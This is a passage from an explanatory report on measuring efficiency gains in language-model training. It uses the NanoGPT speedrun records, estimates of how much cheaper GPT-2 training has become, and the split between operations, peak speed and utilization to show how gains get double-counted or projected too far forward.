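| Hernandez and Brown; Ho and colleagues; Gundlach and colleagues | Operations needed for training | No |
| Grace | Different in each field | Mostly |
| Hippke | Chess strength with fixed computing power | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Dollars for a fixed score | Yes, along with cheaper hardware and lower margins |

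### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the fewest seconds on fixed hardware, eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A run ends when the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.28 on a fixed set of web pages. The organizers (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*) bar contestants from changing the training text and require enough runs to show that a result wasn't luck. They allow almost anything else, so a better training method and faster code count equally.

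The starting program, written by Andrej Karpathy and others, took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the run took 1.43 minutes. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, which is about 400 times faster than the starting program.

The contest doesn't time how long the program takes to compile, which in early 2025 was around five minutes, longer than the three-minute run itself. The organizers did ban one compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but added 25 minutes of compiling.

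### Faster code and better training in the record log

Each record has a one-line description in the log, so the records can be roughly sorted into three groups. Some are clearly faster code, such as a quicker way for the GPUs to exchange the same numbers. Others change the training method, for example by using smaller batches of text or a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model after each batch. The third group combines both kinds of change or lowers the precision of the arithmetic. Multiplying the gains in the rows of the table gives the total gain.

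| Records | Faster code | Mixed or lower precision | Training method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes to 176 seconds | 1.27 | 1.98 | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| 180.8 to 67.6 seconds | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.7 |
| 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | – | 1.7 | – | 1.7 |
| 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | – | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |

(The second row starts higher than the first one ends because the organizers changed the timing rules and reran the record with newer software.)

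Up to the 67.6-second record, records that only made the code faster contributed a speedup of about 1.6 times, compared with almost 10 times for records that changed training methods. Records that mixed the two contributed 2.7 times, so the true share of faster code is probably larger. The 39.9-second record alone combines lower precision, a new optimizer, a shallower model and several other changes.

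The log's one-line descriptions can also mislead. The log describes one record as a higher minimum learning rate and a new schedule for text lengths, but METR adds that Station, the AI system that set the record, also discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings for months. Another person could reasonably sort a dozen of the records differently.

Gundlach instead had AI models estimate the number of operations behind each record. By these estimates, which predate the two latest records, nearly all of the speedup came from fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 came from everything else. A simpler check on the records up to early 2025 gives the same answer. The time fell 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, while the amount of training text fell 13.7-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, so the program processed only 1.1 times as many tokens per second.

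The factors of 1.6 and 1.1 can both be right, because new training methods often slow the program down. For example, the optimizer Muon gets about 1.5 times as much out of each token as the standard optimizer, but it needs extra calculations at every step. A later record spread these calculations over the eight GPUs, which cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Much of this gain from faster code only undid a slowdown that Muon had introduced. The log shows the engineers' gross gains, whereas Gundlach's estimate is net of such slowdowns.

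### Hints from idle processors

Brunborg's record is harder to classify. The GPUs had been doing almost all the work while the CPUs were mostly idle. Brunborg uses the CPUs to go through 37 billion tokens and build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

Measured in seconds, this is a sixfold gain. The table above counts it as a training method because the model learns from different input, but it also uses hardware that was idle, as the parallel loops did in the matrix program. A count of arithmetic operations would miss most of the added work, because building the table for this method is largely lookups and counting. Measured by the amount of text used, the change is a loss, because that table draws on far more text than the model trains on.

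It is also debatable whether the result is the same. The loss target hasn't changed, but the model reaches it partly by looking up passages that it could not have learned. On some rare passages, including quotations from *Moby-Dick*, its loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. But most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, which any language model is meant to predict.

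A separate track of the nanogpt speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster code doesn't improve the score. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 attempts at this track in two weeks. The better agent got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry. But an optimizer that saves a few steps could win even if it makes each step take twice as long.

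### Four estimates for one model

The speedrun may understate the value of faster code because its starting program, written by Karpathy in 2024, was already well optimized. For example, it used FlashAttention. Comparisons that start from OpenAI's original 2019 GPT-2 include more of the earlier engineering work, but their results vary widely.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's own estimate in dollars. OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2, and Karpathy could train a slightly better model for $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

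6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes offers these factors only as a plausibility check, and admits to having no experience of training language models.

METR also cites two estimates of the gain since 2019, Parker Whitfill's of 707-fold in time on fixed hardware and Gundlach's of about 75-fold in cost. The cost figure matches a fall from $50,000 to $672 in Gundlach's post, which ends in 2024 and includes savings from cheaper hardware. Both estimates put the savings in operations at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or about 27 to 41 times over seven years. In Whitfill's estimate, that leaves a factor of roughly 20 for better use of the hardware. Gundlach finds a factor of only 2.25 for the years up to 2024.

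Much of this difference probably comes from whether Whitfill and Gundlach credit the gains from low-precision arithmetic circuits to software or hardware. An H100 can reach its peak speed only when running programs that use these circuits. When a programmer learns to use them on fixed hardware, Whitfill counts the gain as a software improvement. Gundlach divides the fall in cost by the roughly tenfold improvement in peak speed per dollar, which assigns the same gain to hardware.

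The remainder also depends on the peak speed assumed for the hardware. Gundlach uses 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. The peak for 16-bit numbers, which are more common in training, is about half that. Using it would halve the hardware factor and double the remainder, from 2.25 to about 4.5. Gundlach warns that other inputs, such as how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, could be off by a factor of four.

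### Counting utilization twice

Either way of dividing up the gain is acceptable, but mixing them counts some of it twice. Schardl's move to a newer machine shows how this happens. The program tuned for the old machine took 0.39 seconds there and 0.12 on the new one, and a version tuned for the new machine took 0.052. The whole speedup is 0.39 ÷ 0.052 = 7.5, which can be split in two correct ways:

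- **By what the old program gained:** 3.25 from the new machine (0.39 ÷ 0.12) and 2.3 from retuning (0.12 ÷ 0.052).
- **By peak and utilization:** 5.5 from the higher peak and about 1.4 from utilization, which rose from 42% to 58%.

The total speedup was less than the product of the increase in peak speed and the gain from retuning, 5.5 × 2.3 = 12.7. The old program used only 25% of the new machine's peak, so part of the gain from retuning was a recovery of efficiency the program had lost when it moved to that machine.

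Byrnes suspects that estimates of AI progress contain the same error. Suppose a company trains at 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the network between them lowers utilization to 40%. Its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, which makes the program 1.5 times faster. If the company counts that speedup as software progress and also counts the full peak of its new chips as hardware growth, it counts the same gain twice. The same thing happens when a new chip supports lower precision and engineers spend months making training work at that precision.

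Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress amounts to about fourfold a year. He noted that an older estimate of 1.68-fold, which corresponds to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, didn't take efficiency and hardware into account. Byrnes suspects that the new number may therefore cover more than the old one, but this is an inference, since Amodei didn't break the number down in his remark. A number that includes hardware would be a legitimate measure of total progress, but multiplying it by the improvement in chips would count the chips twice.

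### Projecting a catch-up as a trend

An estimate of progress can be correct for one period but a poor guide to the next. If a company raises utilization from 10% to 40% in a year, its training becomes four times faster. It can't repeat that gain the next year, because that would require 160% of peak. On the same chips, with the same operations, it can speed up by at most another factor of 2.5. Byrnes guesses that this kind of engineering can speed up a careless early program about 20-fold, and a more mature one perhaps threefold, but can't deliver a tenfold speedup every two years.

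Catching up can inflate the rate for training methods too. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the speedrun's time fell 15-fold, a rate of about 60-fold a year. METR found that all but one of the first 20 records used or adapted ideas that already existed elsewhere, so contestants were mostly bringing an old design up to date. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. At the earlier pace, the run would have taken three seconds by January 2026, but it still took 86 seconds in March 2026.

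The same gain gives a lower annual rate when it is spread over a longer period. A 31-fold gain over the 22 months that METR covers is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach spreads a gain of about the same size over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year. The longer period is better for measuring the field as a whole, because researchers had developed many of the ideas before the contest began.

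A slow period can also lead people to underestimate later gains. The typical record improved the time by 1 or 2%, and projecting that rate forward would not have predicted Brunborg's record, which cut the time by 83%. That gain came from giving the model a new source of information, and gains of this kind have no limit as easy to calculate as 100% utilization.

### Reporting utilization as a separate factor

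Researchers could avoid both errors by reporting the changes in operations, peak and utilization separately. The product of the three factors equals the measured speedup, so nothing is counted twice. Separate figures also show how much a program could still gain from better utilization. Readers interested in other hardware can look at the saving in operations, which is more likely to carry over, while a company with a fixed set of chips can use the product of all three.

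Gundlach gives another reason to report operations as runs get shorter. The speedrun's clock includes some fixed work, such as loading data, which takes up a larger share of the time as training gets shorter. In a run of a few seconds, a contestant might gain more from faster loading than from a better way to train, and faster loading would be of little use in a training run that lasts for months.

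In practice, the formula doesn't separate hardware from software cleanly, because utilization depends on which operations are counted as useful and peak depends on numerical precision. For example, FlashAttention computes some values twice, and counting the repeats makes its utilization look higher. Or suppose a program runs at 50% of peak with 16-bit numbers, and an engineer converts it to 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. If the program now runs 1.5 times faster, its utilization has fallen to 37.5%. Unless the precision is reported, the speedup would look like better hardware and worse software, even though the chip is the same. Utilization is also not very informative for programs that wait for memory.

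Methods and code are also often designed together. Muon, an optimizer, has to transform a matrix at every step. According to Jordan and colleagues, the exact calculation is so slow that it would have made Muon useless, so they use an approximation that needs only a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. Muon's saving in training steps is therefore available only because of a choice made for speed, and dividing the gain between the method and the implementation would be arbitrary.

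Counting faster code as a separate factor can also hide valuable work. Byrnes points out that as chips get faster and companies connect more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep utilization where it was. The reported factor would stay at 1.0 each year, even though it might have fallen to a half or a tenth without that work. Nobody runs the badly tuned version on 100,000 chips to find out. Gundlach adds that techniques such as FlashAttention matter less for saving money on a given model than for making much larger models practical, a benefit that comparisons at a fixed model size leave out.
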